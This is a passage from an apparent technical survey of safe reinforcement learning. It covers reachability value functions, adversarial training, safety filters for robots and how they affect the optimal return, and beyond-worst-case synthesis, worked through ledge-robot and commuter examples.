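The further away the failure is, the closer γ has to be to 1. If a crash is unavoidable in n steps, and the margin is 1 until then and −1 at the crash, the discounted value is 1 − 2γⁿ. This is negative only if γⁿ is above one half. For a crash 100 steps away, γ has to be above 0.993, and reducing an error to 1% of its initial size can then take more than 600 updates. Programmers therefore often start with a lower γ and raise it during training.

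Random next states cause a different error. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) uses the discounted recursion with an opponent, but averages V over the random next states that can follow a given action and disturbance. As γ approaches 1, it treats states with a value of zero or more as safe. This is correct if the action and disturbance determine the next state. Otherwise, the average can be positive even when one of the possible next states is a failure.

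### Two repairs from 2026

El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, found a discounted recursion that keeps the sign right. They discount the margins themselves, so a run scores the lowest of g(x₀), γg(x₁), γ²g(x₂) and so on. Multiplying a margin by a positive number can't change its sign. They work in continuous time, without an opponent, and mainly on the problem of reaching a target, but they note that the argument for avoiding failure is analogous. In the step-by-step game, the same idea gives

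V(x) = min{ g(x), γ max over u of min over d of V(f(x, u, d)) }

This is also a contraction. On the ledge it gives V(1) = −0.5γ and V(2) = −0.5γ², both negative for every γ. But positions 3, 4 and 5 all get exactly 0, because the discounted margins of an endless safe run shrink towards zero. The values of unsafe states also approach zero as failure gets further away. With γ = 0.9 and a margin of −0.5 at the crash, a state 50 steps before an unavoidable crash has a value of about −0.0026. The exact value has the correct sign, but a network would have to be very accurate to get the sign right.

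*λ-Reachability* looks more than one step ahead in each update. The program draws a random number of steps n, with an average of 1/(1 − λ), and takes the lowest margin observed over those steps. With probability δⁿ, this minimum also includes the network's estimate for the final state. Chen, Li and colleagues prove that the update is a contraction for any δ below 1, and that its solution approaches the true value as λ approaches 1. Accuracy and convergence thus depend on separate settings. With λ and δ both at 0.99, each update on average cuts the largest error at least in half, while the discounted recursion with γ = 0.99 guarantees only a 1% reduction.

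They tested it on a simulated humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, with random pushes to unbalance it. They measured how often the learned value labelled a state as safe when the robot later fell or collided:

| Task | Discounted recursion | *λ-Reachability* |
|---|---|---|
| Flat ground, simulated | 49.3% | 0.2% |
| Rough ground, simulated | 59.7% | 6.5% |
| Thrown balls, simulated | 60.5% | 6.1% |
| Flat ground, real robot | 45.2% | 20.3% |
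| Thrown balls, real robot | 72.2% | 30.5% |

With λ = 0, which reduces the method to one-step updates, it did about as badly in simulation as the discounted recursion, so most of the gain in simulation came from looking further ahead. On the real robot, the method still missed many failures. It also evaluates one given policy under the pushes in the data, without searching for the best controller or the worst disturbance, so it does not solve the game.

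### Training a controller against an opponent

*Adversarial reinforcement learning* does look for both. Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2023), in *ISAACS*, train three networks together. The *control actor* chooses an action for each state, and the *disturbance actor* chooses a disturbance. The shared *critic* estimates Q(x, u, d), the safety value when the present move is u and d and both sides play well afterwards. In Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, which builds on ISAACS, training repeats these steps:

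1. The two actors play against each other in a simulator. The control actor picks u, the disturbance actor sees u and picks d, and the simulator returns the next state and its margin. The program stores each such step.
2. The program draws stored steps at random and adjusts the critic to reduce its squared error against the discounted recursion. The present actors supply the next u and d, so the program does not have to search through all actions and disturbances.
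3. It adjusts the control actor to raise the critic's estimate and the disturbance actor to lower it.

If both actors learn at the same speed, each may keep adapting to an opponent that has already changed. ISAACS therefore also keeps a leaderboard of earlier versions and ranks them by having them play each other. *MAGICS* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) lets the disturbance actor learn faster, so it stays close to the best reply to the current controller. The paper proves that this training converges locally, meaning it reaches an equilibrium if it starts close enough to one.

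Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Gameplay Filters*, applied adversarial training to walking robots. A *safety filter* passes the safe actions of a *task policy*, which pursues the robot's job without regard to safety, and replaces the unsafe ones with actions from a *fallback policy*. In these methods, the fallback policy is the trained control actor. They say existing filters for walking robots restrict agility too much because they rely on simplified local models.

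### Tests on a pendulum and a walking robot

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues used the three networks to build a smoother filter. An ordinary filter lets the task policy act freely until its next action could leave the safe set. Theirs uses a *control barrier function*, which limits how much safety value the machine may lose in one step. For example, the rule could require the worst next value to be at least 70% of the present one. At position 5 of the ledge, where the value is 4.5, the robot may then stand still, since the worst next value is 3.5. It may not move by −1, although an ordinary filter would allow that. The filter picks the permitted action closest to the one the task policy proposed. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues prove that the true safety value can serve as the barrier function on the whole maximal safe set, because the fallback policy can always stop the value from falling.

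They first tested the method on an inverted pendulum, which has only two state variables, so they could compare the learned safe set with a grid solution. The two nearly matched. They then started 20 runs near the edge of each of three safe sets, the learned one and two hand-designed ones, and numerically computed the worst disturbance against each filter. None of the runs failed, even though one of the hand-designed barriers is not valid under the pendulum's torque limit, so 20 successful runs are weak evidence of safety.

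The harder test was a simulated four-legged robot with a 36-dimensional state. A learned opponent could push the robot's torso at any point and in any direction with up to 50 newtons. A trial failed if a monitored corner of the torso came within 10 centimetres of the ground. Over 50 trials per method, the robot stayed safe in 16% of trials without a filter, 38% with an ordinary filter and 100% with the barrier filter.

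With the exact safety value, the ordinary filter would also have kept the robot safe in every trial that started inside the safe set. Its failures, according to Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, came from errors in the network, which matter more when the filter waits until the last moment to intervene. Fifty trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%. The test also favoured the barrier filter, because that filter predicts the worst push with the same disturbance network that pushed the robot in the trials. A different opponent might have used pushes that the filter did not predict.

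### What a learned value cannot guarantee

A weak control actor tends to make the estimated value too low, which leads only to unnecessary caution, but a weak disturbance actor makes it too high, which is dangerous. Suppose the disturbance actor on the ledge never learns to push by 2 at the exposed positions and always pushes by 1. The robot can then stay at positions 1 and 2 by moving +1, so training labels both as safe, but a real gust of 2 could throw it off the cliff from position 1.

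More training does not necessarily help, because networks improve through small changes. For example, wind might be able to push a drone up to 2 metres to the left, which leaves it half a metre from a wall, or up to 3 metres to the right, into a tree. If the disturbance actor has learned to push left as hard as it can, a slightly weaker push only makes the drone safer, so small changes never lead the actor to push the drone into the tree. Such an outcome is a *local minimax solution*, in which neither side can gain by changing its policy slightly. The robustness result from Oh, Nguyen and colleagues for the learned filter has the same limit, because it assumes that the disturbance policy is locally optimal and covers only disturbance policies close to it, not every sequence in D.

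### Simulating the fallback before each action

Engineers can regain a guarantee by checking the fallback policy during operation. Before the machine takes an action chosen by the task policy, the filter simulates that action followed by the fallback policy for a fixed number of steps. If the simulated run avoids failure and reaches a *terminal safe set*, where the machine can certainly stay safe forever, the filter allows the action. Otherwise the machine uses the fallback policy.

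This works because the machine always has a checked escape route. It takes a new action only if the check finds an escape route from the next state. Otherwise, it follows the route from the last successful check. The machine stays safe even if the networks are inaccurate. A badly trained fallback policy fails the check more often, which makes the machine more cautious.

The guarantee holds only if the machine starts in a state with a checked escape route and each simulation finishes before the next action is due. The designer must also know a terminal safe set. This is easy for the simulated car in Oh and colleagues' 2025 experiments because the car can stop. It is harder for a robot in mid-stride.

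The simulation must also cover every disturbance in D. A single run is enough only if the model is exact and there are no disturbances. ISAACS computes a tube around the simulated fallback run that contains all the states the disturbances could lead to. The filter then adds the vehicle's size and checks the tube for collisions. The filter in *Gameplay Filters* instead simulates games against the learned opponent and blocks actions that would lose them. This requires less computation than checking all disturbances, but it can miss dangers that the opponent has not learned to exploit.

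On the ledge, let the fallback policy be +1 and the terminal safe set be positions 4 and 5. A robot at position 5 may stand still, because every gust leaves it at 4 or 5. A filter that checks all gusts would block a move of −1 from position 5, because the robot could land on position 3 and a steady push of 1 could hold it there. This is too cautious, because position 3 is safe. A filter that simulates only calm air is not cautious enough. It would let a robot at position 3 stand still, because in the simulation the robot then walks to position 4, but a push of 1 could take it to position 2 first.

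## How can one controller maximise expected reward and still meet a worst-case constraint?

A designer can solve the mixed problem in two stages. First, the designer uses the game between controller and disturbance to find the safe actions at each state, and builds a safety filter that executes only those actions. Then the designer trains a task policy to maximise expected return with the filter in place, so the training needs no separate safety constraint. If the filter blocks only unsafe actions, the trained policy can achieve as high an expected return as the best policy that meets the constraint.

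### The perfect safety filter

Let φ(x, u) be the action that a safety filter executes when the task policy proposes u at state x, and let Safe(x) be the set of safe actions there, which keep every possible next state in the maximal safe set. Hsu and colleagues call a filter *perfect*, or least restrictive, if it has two properties at every state in the maximal safe set:

1. φ(x, u) belongs to Safe(x), whatever u is.
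2. φ(x, u) = u whenever u belongs to Safe(x).

The first property prevents failure, and the second prevents needless interference. With the exact safety value V, an engineer can write such a filter in one line. The filter passes u if the minimum of V(f(x, u, d)) over d is at least zero, and otherwise executes the fallback action.

The definition does not specify which safe action replaces an unsafe one. A *switching* filter executes the fallback policy's action, while a *projection* filter executes the safe action closest to the proposal. Both filters are perfect on the ledge, but they can choose different actions. At position 3, the only safe action is +1, so both filters always execute it. At position 4, the switching filter replaces a proposal of −1 with +1, because its fallback is always +1, while the projection filter replaces it with 0.

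### From a constraint to a filtered process

Oh and colleagues write the constrained problem as a *safety-critical Markov decision process*, an ordinary Markov decision process with a failure set added. The task is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those that avoid the failure set at all times with probability one. This is stricter than the usual constraint in safe reinforcement learning, which limits the expected total cost of violations and so permits rare failures as long as the average stays low.

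They define Safe(x) as the set of actions for which every next state reached with positive probability lies in the maximal safe set. On the ledge, this gives the same safe actions as the game, as long as every push in D has positive probability.

Restricting a policy to safe actions does not exclude any policy that meets the constraint. A policy that sometimes takes an unsafe action at a state in the maximal safe set has a positive probability of leaving the set. Oh and colleagues prove that from outside the set, no stationary policy (one whose choice depends only on the present state) avoids failure with probability one. If one did, the states from which it succeeds could be added to the maximal safe set, so the set would not be maximal. The policy that sometimes takes an unsafe action therefore has a positive probability of failure.

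The *filtered process* is the same machine with the filter built in. A learning program may propose any action, but the reward and the next state depend on the filter's output, φ(x, u), so no proposal can lead to failure. The program needs no information about the filter. It records the state, its proposal, the reward and the next state, as it would for any other machine.

### Why both problems have the same best return

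Let W(x) be an estimate of the best expected return from state x. In the constrained problem, one step of Bellman's recursion turns W into

max over u in Safe(x) of { r(x, u) + γ E[W(x′)] }

where x′ is the random next state after action u. In the filtered process, the corresponding step is

max over all u of { r(x, φ(x, u)) + γ E[W(x′)] }

where x′ is now the next state after action φ(x, u). The proof by Oh and colleagues then takes four steps.

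1. The filter's possible outputs at x are exactly the actions in Safe(x). By the first property, every output is safe. By the second, every safe action is an output, because the filter returns it unchanged.
2. The two recursions therefore agree for every W. The expression in the second pair of braces depends on u only through φ(x, u). As u runs through all actions, φ(x, u) runs through the safe ones, so both maxima are over the same numbers.
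3. Each recursion is a contraction with factor γ, so it has only one solution. Since the recursions are identical, the best return in the filtered process equals the best safe return at every state in the maximal safe set.
4. Suppose a policy comes within ε of the best return in the filtered process. If the real machine runs it through the same filter, it executes the same actions and collects the same rewards. All those actions are safe, so the policy also comes within ε of the best safe return.

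The ε is there because learning rarely reaches the exact optimum, and because a problem with infinitely many actions may not have one.

No policy that the program tries during training can cause a failure, provided every run starts in the maximal safe set. The filtered process is an ordinary Markov decision process with bounded rewards, so an algorithm that converges on such processes also converges here, as long as its own conditions on exploration and step sizes still hold. The theorem doesn't give a rate of convergence.

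The proof is short because the definition of a perfect filter already contains most of what it needs. Hsu and colleagues stated the separation for a general disturbance set in 2023. The same four steps also cover the mixed problem, in which D determines the safe actions and p determines the expected return, provided that every disturbance with positive probability belongs to D. Otherwise the machine could leave the maximal safe set, and the filter would then have no safe action to choose.

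### What the constraint costs on the ledge

The theorem compares the filtered policy with the best safe policy, and a policy that takes risks may earn far more than either. Suppose the robot on the ledge earns a reward of 0, 6, 3, 2 or 1 per step at positions 1 to 5 respectively, and nothing once it has fallen. At each step, a gust gives the strongest push possible at the robot's position with probability 0.01, and otherwise there is no push. The discount factor is 0.9.

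The safe robot may not stand at position 3, so its best choice is to stand at position 4 and return there whenever a gust moves it. This gives two equations:

W(4) = 2 + 0.9 × (0.99 W(4) + 0.01 W(3))

W(3) = 3 + 0.9 × (0.99 W(4) + 0.01 W(3))

Subtracting one from the other gives W(3) = W(4) + 1. Putting that into the first gives 0.1 × W(4) = 2.009, so W(4) is about 20.1.

Without the constraint, the best policy walks to position 2 and stays there. Each step there earns 6 and carries a 1% risk of a fall, so W(2) = 6 + 0.9 × 0.99 × W(2), which gives W(2) ≈ 55.0. From position 4, the robot needs two steps to reach position 2, and its return is about 49.3.

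| Position | Reward | Best safe action | Best safe return | Best action without constraint | Return without constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | none | none | +1 | 49.0 |
| 2 | 6 | none | none | 0 | 55.0 |
| 3 | 3 | +1 | 21.1 | −1 | 52.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 20.1 | −1 | 49.3 |
| 5 | 1 | −1 | 19.1 | −1 | 45.4 |

The unconstrained robot has about a 63% chance of falling within 100 steps. This barely lowers its expected return, because with a discount factor of 0.9 most of the return comes from the first few dozen steps. The constraint reduces the return from 49.3 to 20.1, and the perfect filter doesn't reduce it further. Someone who hears that filtering doesn't reduce performance could easily expect a return of 49.3 instead of 20.1.

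Guarding against gusts that never come can also reduce reward. Suppose D contains gusts but p gives them a probability of zero. Standing at position 2 would then never lead to a fall, and the robot could earn 53.3 from position 4 by standing there. A filter built for D still keeps the robot out of position 2, so the robot earns 20. If the safe actions were based on the support of p instead, as in the definition by Oh and colleagues, position 2 would be allowed. The theorem holds for both filters, but the best safe return used in it is 20 for the first and 53.3 for the second.

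### Filters that block too much

Hsu and colleagues concede that for most robots of practical interest, nobody can compute a perfect filter in reasonable time. Practical filters that guarantee safety usually block some safe actions too. On the ledge, the filter that simulates the fallback policy against all gusts also forbids standing still at position 4, because gusts could leave the robot stuck at position 3. The robot must go to position 5 and can do little there except wait. Its best return from position 4 drops to about 11.1, although it could get 20.1 without any risk.

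Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, trace this kind of caution to the test the filters use. The filters check whether the fallback policy could still keep the machine safe, so they may override a task policy that would have stayed safe without help. For example, a car crossing a junction can't safely stop halfway, but it can stop on the far side. A filter that only checks braking after the next step will keep the car from entering. A method called gatekeeper also checks braking later and picks the latest safe moment. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper leaves the task policy alone in every state where the simpler check does, and possibly in more.

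A weaker version of the theorem holds for a restrictive filter. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) prove that the best policy under such a filter is optimal among the policies the filter can certify. Its return is therefore at most the best safe return, and equals it if the filter can certify some best safe policy. To get closer, they train the fallback policy to reach a small certified region quickly, which enlarges the set of states where the filter lets the task policy act. Their theory assumes a known model without disturbances. In tests on keeping a vehicle in its lane and flying a loop with a quadrotor with ten state variables, their policies were always safe and achieved higher reward than the alternatives.

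Extra caution does not always reduce the return. The smoother barrier filter from the previous section, with its 70% rule, lets the robot stand still at position 4, so its best return from there remains 20.1. At position 5, the filter forbids a move of −1, so the robot has to wait for a gust to push it to position 4, and its best return drops from 19.1 to 10.8.

### The Safety Gymnasium experiment

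Oh and colleagues tested the two-stage method on Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning. In both tasks, a car with two separately driven wheels must stay inside a square wall. In the Goal task, it drives to a fixed target without touching any of four pillars. In the Circle task, it earns more reward the faster it drives along a circle.

They used two filters, both based on a learned safety value and a learned fallback policy. The value-based filter relies directly on the learned value. The rollout filter simulates the fallback policy before each action and requires the simulated car to nearly stop within 100 steps. They trained the task policies with soft actor-critic (SAC), a common learning algorithm.

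For comparison, they ran SAC without a filter, ending each training run at the first violation. They also ran constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which limits the expected cost of violations. They ran each method five times with different random seeds and compared the violations after 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

| Method | Violations during training | Return on Goal | Return on Circle |
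|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with rollout filter | none | about the same as SAC | highest |
| SAC with value-based filter | some, but fewer than without a filter | about the same as SAC | about the same as SAC |
| SAC without filter | most on Circle, second-most on Goal | high | below the rollout filter |
| CPO | most on Goal, second-most on Circle | much lower, equal after longer training | very low, similar to SAC after longer training |

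On Circle, the car earned a higher return with the rollout filter than without it. The unfiltered car could have driven in exactly the same way, so unfiltered SAC must have settled on a worse policy. Oh and colleagues suggest that fast driving near the wall causes many crashes during unfiltered exploration, while the filter keeps the car on runs it can learn something useful from. On Goal, the shortest path is often free of obstacles, and the filter made less difference to the speed of learning.

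The experiment is good evidence that a filter need not hinder learning, but it leaves much of the mixed problem untested. Neither task rewards the car for staying in a dangerous place, as the ledge does at position 2, so the constraint itself may have reduced the reward very little. The rollout filter simulates a single run for each proposal and does not search for the worst disturbance. The violation counts also leave out the two million additional steps used to train the fallback policy.

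### Chattering

Fedorov and Candelieri (2018), in *Reachability-based safe learning for optimal control problem*, objected that a least restrictive filter separates learning from safety when the task policy is trained without it. The learning controller has no representation of the unsafe region, so it may keep steering towards that region, and the filter's abrupt corrections can have unexpected physical effects. Engineers call the resulting back-and-forth motion *chattering*.

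In the ledge example, the best unconstrained policy proposes −1 at positions 3, 4 and 5 because it is heading for position 2. At position 4, the switching filter replaces −1 with +1, which takes the robot to position 5. −1 is safe there, so the robot returns to position 4. The robot keeps alternating between the two positions, earning 2 and 1 in turn, for a return of about 15.4 from position 4. A policy trained with the same filter in place learns to stand still at position 4 and earns 20.1.

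With the projection filter, the same untrained combination would also have earned 20.1, because that filter replaces −1 with 0 at position 4. The choice of replacement can therefore greatly affect the return of a policy trained without the filter, although it doesn't affect the best return after training with the filter.

*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) measured the effect on a small quadrotor, the Crazyflie 2.0. In simulation, the drone had to follow a figure of eight that extended slightly beyond its permitted area, so the task and the filter were bound to conflict. The best possible return was 250. The controller trained with the filter also received a penalty for each correction and started every training run from a safe state.

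| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Rate of change of inputs | Training steps with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 | 82.8% |
| No filter, penalty for violations | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 | 67.0% |
| With filter | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 | 0.22% |

Adding the filter after ordinary training reduced the return from 222.1 to 200.2, and training with the filter recovered more than half of that loss. The few remaining violations in training occurred because the filter's limits were slightly soft. No method violated the constraints in the final tests with the filter on.

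Penalising violations during unfiltered training worked nearly as well, and the difference between 210.3 and 214.1 is small given the spread of about 14 in each figure. In flights with a real drone, where the maximum return was 375, the returns were 263.5 with neither filter nor penalty, 311.7 with the penalty and 316.1 with the filter. The clearer advantage of training with the filter is that the drone rarely breaks the constraints while it learns.

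A policy trained with the filter can come to depend on its corrections, so removing the filter later is risky, as the return of 31.2 illustrates. The theorem also applies only if the machine uses the same filter in training and in operation.

### Action aliasing

Even training through the filter can fail to find the best safe policy. Suppose a drone's filter limits its speed to 5 metres per second, and the best safe speed is 3. Proposals of 6, 8 and 12 all become 5 and earn the same return. A program that improves its proposals in small steps gains nothing by moving from 12 to 11, so it may never reach 3. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this *action aliasing*. The theorem still holds, because the best return is achievable even if the program doesn't find it.

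Programmers can treat the filter as part of the environment during learning, as in the filtered process, or as the last layer of the policy. The second option lets the program calculate how each change in the proposal would change the executed action. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best return is the same in both cases. Aliasing also affects both. When the filter is in the environment, an accurate estimate of the return is the same for all proposals that lead to the same action. When it is in the policy, the calculated effect of a change in the proposal is zero in directions that leave the action unchanged.

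They argue that the first problem is milder, since it fully appears only if the estimate is perfect. They compared the two designs on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a navigation task and a building's heating. For policies without randomness, the filter in the environment often did better, and several runs with the filter in the policy never converged. For the type of random policy they tested, the two designs gave identical results.

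The usual remedy is a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and the executed action. A proposal of 12 then incurs a larger penalty than one of 11, so the program does better by lowering its proposal. In principle the penalty doesn't change the best return, because a perfect filter passes safe actions unchanged, so a policy that proposes the best safe action directly incurs no penalty.

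The weight of the penalty matters in practice. If the best action is close to the limit, a program that explores at random will sometimes propose unsafe actions, so a heavy penalty pushes it further from the limit than necessary. In simulations by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, the return fell from 214.1 to 202.4 when they raised the weight from 1 to 100. Markgraf and colleagues found that for random policies the penalty helped considerably on the pendulum and the quadrotor, but slightly reduced the return in the navigation task, where the best safe path runs close to the obstacles.

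### Learning safety and performance together

A designer can also train one policy for both aims, without a separate filter. Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances*, maximise expected reward while requiring the safety value of the chosen action to stay at zero or more against a learned opponent. They enforce this with a *Lagrange multiplier*, a weight on violations that training adjusts along with the policy. On classic control tasks, their policies never violated the constraints against the learned opponent, while other methods often did. But the condition applies only during training, so nothing blocks an unsafe action if the finished policy still proposes one.

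Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, compared the two approaches in a game between four-legged robots. Each robot tried to cross the other's line first, and lost at once if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. Training a filter first and then training the task policy through it beat eight methods that train a single policy for both aims, with 3,900 trials for each pairing. They also extended the theorem to such games. If both sides use perfect filters, an equilibrium of the filtered game is an equilibrium among safe policies, so neither side can gain by switching to another safe policy. The result does not cover an opponent that may break the rules.

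The theorem assumes that the filter stays the same throughout training, which is a problem if the filter must also be learned. In *FAITH* (2026), the filter learns from stored experience while the task policy trains with the filter in place, and the reward has no safety term. The program keeps old records of unsafe and nearly unsafe steps so that the filter stays accurate on such steps as the task policy changes.

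In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) instead alternate between training a safety filter inside a learned model of the machine and training the task policy with that filter held fixed. They use the new data from each round to improve the model. The filter also avoids states where the model is unreliable, so it becomes less restrictive as the model improves. On a cart that balances a pole and on a simulated walker, this reduced failures during training by a factor of at least 100 compared with established methods. Because the noise in their setting has no upper bound, they can't guarantee safety forever, so the filter aims only for a high probability of safety over a limited time.

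## What if the guarantee concerns total cost and not forbidden states?

Some guarantees limit a total rather than forbid particular states. For example, a courier may promise delivery within an hour. The courier breaks that promise if the total time exceeds an hour, even though no single minute of the trip is a failure.

Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues (2013), in *Meet Your Expectations With Guarantees*, called the mixed problem for such totals *beyond worst-case synthesis*. Given two thresholds μ and ν, the task is to find one policy for which

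- the total cost stays below μ against every opponent, and
- the expected total cost is below ν when the disturbances follow a given random model.

The second condition matters only if ν is below μ, because an average cannot exceed a limit that holds for every run. *Non-Zero Sum Games for Reactive Synthesis* (2015) makes the same point for rewards. As before, the opponent may make moves that have zero probability in the random model.

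### Getting to work within an hour

In the main example, a commuter has an important meeting and must get to work in less than 60 minutes, but also wants a short journey on average. Cycling always takes 45 minutes. Driving takes 1 minute plus 20, 30 or 70 minutes, depending on traffic, with probabilities 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The car has the lowest average, 33 minutes, but takes 71 minutes in heavy traffic.

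The commuter can also walk 2 minutes to the station. With probability 0.9, the train leaves at once and takes 35 minutes. Otherwise, after a 1-minute delay, the commuter can either wait 3 minutes and try again with the same probabilities or walk home in 2 minutes.

| Policy | Average (minutes) | Longest (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 33.00 | 71 |
| Train, always wait | 37.44 | no limit |
| Train, home for the bicycle after 3 delays | 37.45 | 58 |
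| Train, home for the bicycle after 2 delays | 37.53 | 54 |
| Train, home for the bicycle after 1 delay | 38.30 | 50 |
| Bicycle | 45.00 | 45 |

The best policy that meets the limit is to go home after three delays. Under this policy, the commuter arrives after 37 minutes with probability 0.9, after 41 with probability 0.09, after 45 with probability 0.009 and after 58 with probability 0.001. Waiting for a fourth delay could make the journey last 62 minutes.

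Someone who always waits might wait forever. Randour (2016), in *Reconciling Rationality and Stochasticity*, notes that this has probability zero, but that the possibility still rules the policy out. Meeting the guarantee takes only about half a second longer on average than always waiting, and about four and a half minutes longer than taking the car.

### Why the commuter has to keep count

The best policy requires memory, because the commuter should wait after the first and second delays but not after the third. A memoryless policy chooses the same action every time the commuter is in the waiting room. If that action is to wait, the delays may never end. If it is to go home, the policy then chooses the train again, and the commuter can go back and forth forever. Choosing at random doesn't help, since the same choice could come up every time. The only memoryless policy that meets the limit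 is to cycle, which takes 7.5 minutes longer on average than the best policy.

A safety filter on states does not have this problem, because whether a machine can still avoid the failure set does not depend on how it reached its current state. Standing still at position 4 of the ledge is safe whatever happened before. In the waiting room, however, waiting is acceptable 3 minutes after leaving home but not 11 minutes after.

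A memoryless rule is enough if the state includes both the place and the minutes elapsed so far, because the waiting room at minute 3 and the waiting room at minute 11 are then different states. In the waiting room, the commuter waits at minutes 3 and 7 and goes home at minute 11. At home, the commuter takes the train at minute 0 and the bicycle at minute 13.

The time limit then becomes an ordinary failure set, which contains every state where 60 minutes have passed and the commuter is not yet at work. Since every move takes at least a minute, a commuter who never enters this set must reach work in time, so the two-stage method of the previous section works here too.

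The drawback is the number of states. The example has five places: home, the station, the waiting room, the road and work. Each needs a separate copy for every minute from 0 to 59 and one more for "too late", which makes 305 states. If the clock counted seconds, there would be 18,005.

The filter needs only a clock and a short list of guaranteed travel times to work: 45 minutes from home, 47 from the waiting room, 48 from the station and 70 from the road. It allows an action if the time so far, the time the action takes and the guaranteed time from the next place add up to less than 60 minutes. At minute 11, waiting would bring the commuter back to the station at minute 14, and 14 + 48 = 62, so the filter forbids it. Finding the best average time requires the larger state space, because the expected remaining time depends on which actions the filter still allows as time passes.

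### Solving the shortest-path problem

Computer scientists call problems of this kind *shortest-path* problems, whether the cost is time, money or fuel. All costs are positive whole numbers, and the controller has to reach a target. The algorithm by Bruyère and colleagues has three steps:

1. Unfold the game. Make a copy of each place for every total cost below the threshold, and one more for all totals that reach or exceed it.
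2. Delete the losing branches. Work backwards from the target to find every state from which the controller can force an arrival within the limit, and remove all other states.
3. Restore the probabilities and find the policy with the lowest expected cost on what remains.

Every policy on the remaining graph meets the limit, and every policy that meets the limit corresponds to one on this graph. The third step therefore cannot break the guarantee or rule out a better policy that meets the limit.

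For the commuter, the second step removes the car and the option to wait at minute 11. The third step then compares the remaining options, starting with the latest:

| Minutes so far, in the waiting room | Expected further minutes if waiting | Expected further minutes if going home |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | not allowed | 47.0 |
| 7 | 39.3 | 40.3 |
| 3 | 38.5 | 39.5 |

At minutes 3 and 7, going home is only a minute worse than waiting, because the commuter still has time to walk back and try the train again. At minute 11, the commuter only has time for the bicycle. From home at minute 0, taking the train takes an expected 2 + 0.9 × 35 + 0.1 × (1 + 38.5) = 37.45 minutes.

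Solving for the worst case alone or the average alone takes *polynomial time*, meaning the number of computing steps grows at most as a fixed power of the length of the problem's description. The combined algorithm takes *pseudo-polynomial* time, because the number of steps also depends on the threshold's numerical value. Changing the limit from 60 minutes to 3,600 seconds adds two digits to the description but makes the unfolded graph about sixty times as large.

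A much faster method probably does not exist, since Bruyère and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard. A polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. In their proof, the journey first passes a list of n numbers and adds each one to the cost with probability one half, so all 2ⁿ subsets are equally likely. The controller then chooses between two routes. The first has a low expected cost in the random model, but the opponent can make its cost high, so the controller may take it only if the numbers added so far have a small enough sum. The second has a higher expected cost but always meets the limit. The lowest expected cost therefore depends on how many of the 2ⁿ subsets have a small sum, and counting them is known to be hard.

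The memory needed can also grow in proportion to the cost limit. In another of their examples, the controller can repeatedly try an action that costs 2 and has an even chance of reaching the target, or take a certain route that costs about half the limit. The best policy is to try the risky action as many times as the limit allows while still leaving enough for the certain route, so the controller has to count up to about a quarter of the limit. If the limit is 13 and the certain route costs 6, it tries the risky action up to three times, for a total cost of at most 12 and an average of 4.25.

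### Guaranteeing a long-run average

A machine that runs indefinitely has no target where its costs can be totaled. Bruyère and colleagues therefore also study the *mean payoff*, the average reward per step over an endless run. The controller must keep this average above μ against every opponent and its expected value above ν under the random model.

Unfolding does not work here because the effect of any finite loss on the average shrinks to zero as the run goes on, so no total loss is large enough to settle the outcome. But this also lets a controller take risks and make up for the losses later.

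In one version of an example from the paper, the controller chooses in every round between a certain gain of 2 and a gamble that wins 15 or loses 10 with equal probability. The gamble has the higher average, 2.5, but an opponent could make it lose every time. Suppose the controller must guarantee a long-run average above zero. It can do so as follows:

1. Gamble for K rounds and add up the results.
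2. If the total is positive, start again.
3. Otherwise, take the certain gain for 5K + 1 rounds, and then start again.

Even if the controller loses all K gambles, the recovery earns 10K + 2, which is 2 more than the loss.

| K | Chance that a stretch needs recovery | Expected average per round | Guaranteed average per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 2.17 | 0.033 |
| 100 | 2.8% | 2.44 | 0.0033 |
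| 1,000 | less than one in a billion | 2.50 | 0.00033 |

As K grows, the recovery lengthens in proportion, but the chance of needing it falls exponentially. With long enough stretches, the expected average gets as close to 2.5 as one likes. Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues (2014), in *Expectations or Guarantees?*, write that the worst-case guarantee comes "almost for free". The highest average the controller can secure against an opponent is 2. A designer can also demand any guaranteed average below that, but the recoveries then have to be longer.

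The guarantee is weak over any short period, though. With K = 1,000, an opponent can push the controller 10,000 below its starting total before the recovery begins. This may not matter for a factory's average output, but it matters for a battery or a bank account that must never be empty. Requiring the running total to stay above a limit would again be a constraint on states, with the total as part of the state.

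Larger systems may contain several regions where the controller can stay forever under the random model. Only these regions matter for the expected average, because with probability one the run eventually stays in one of them. Bruyère and colleagues call a region winning if the controller can also secure the guaranteed average there against an opponent limited to moves with positive probability. Their algorithm first shifts all rewards so that the guaranteed average is zero. It then sets the rewards outside the winning regions to zero and maximises the expected average. If the opponent makes a move that has zero probability under the random model, the controller switches permanently to its worst-case policy. Because of that zero probability, the switch doesn't reduce the expected average.

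| Problem | Worst case alone | Average alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path: time | polynomial | polynomial | pseudo-polynomial, NP-hard |
| Shortest path: memory | none | none | up to pseudo-polynomial |
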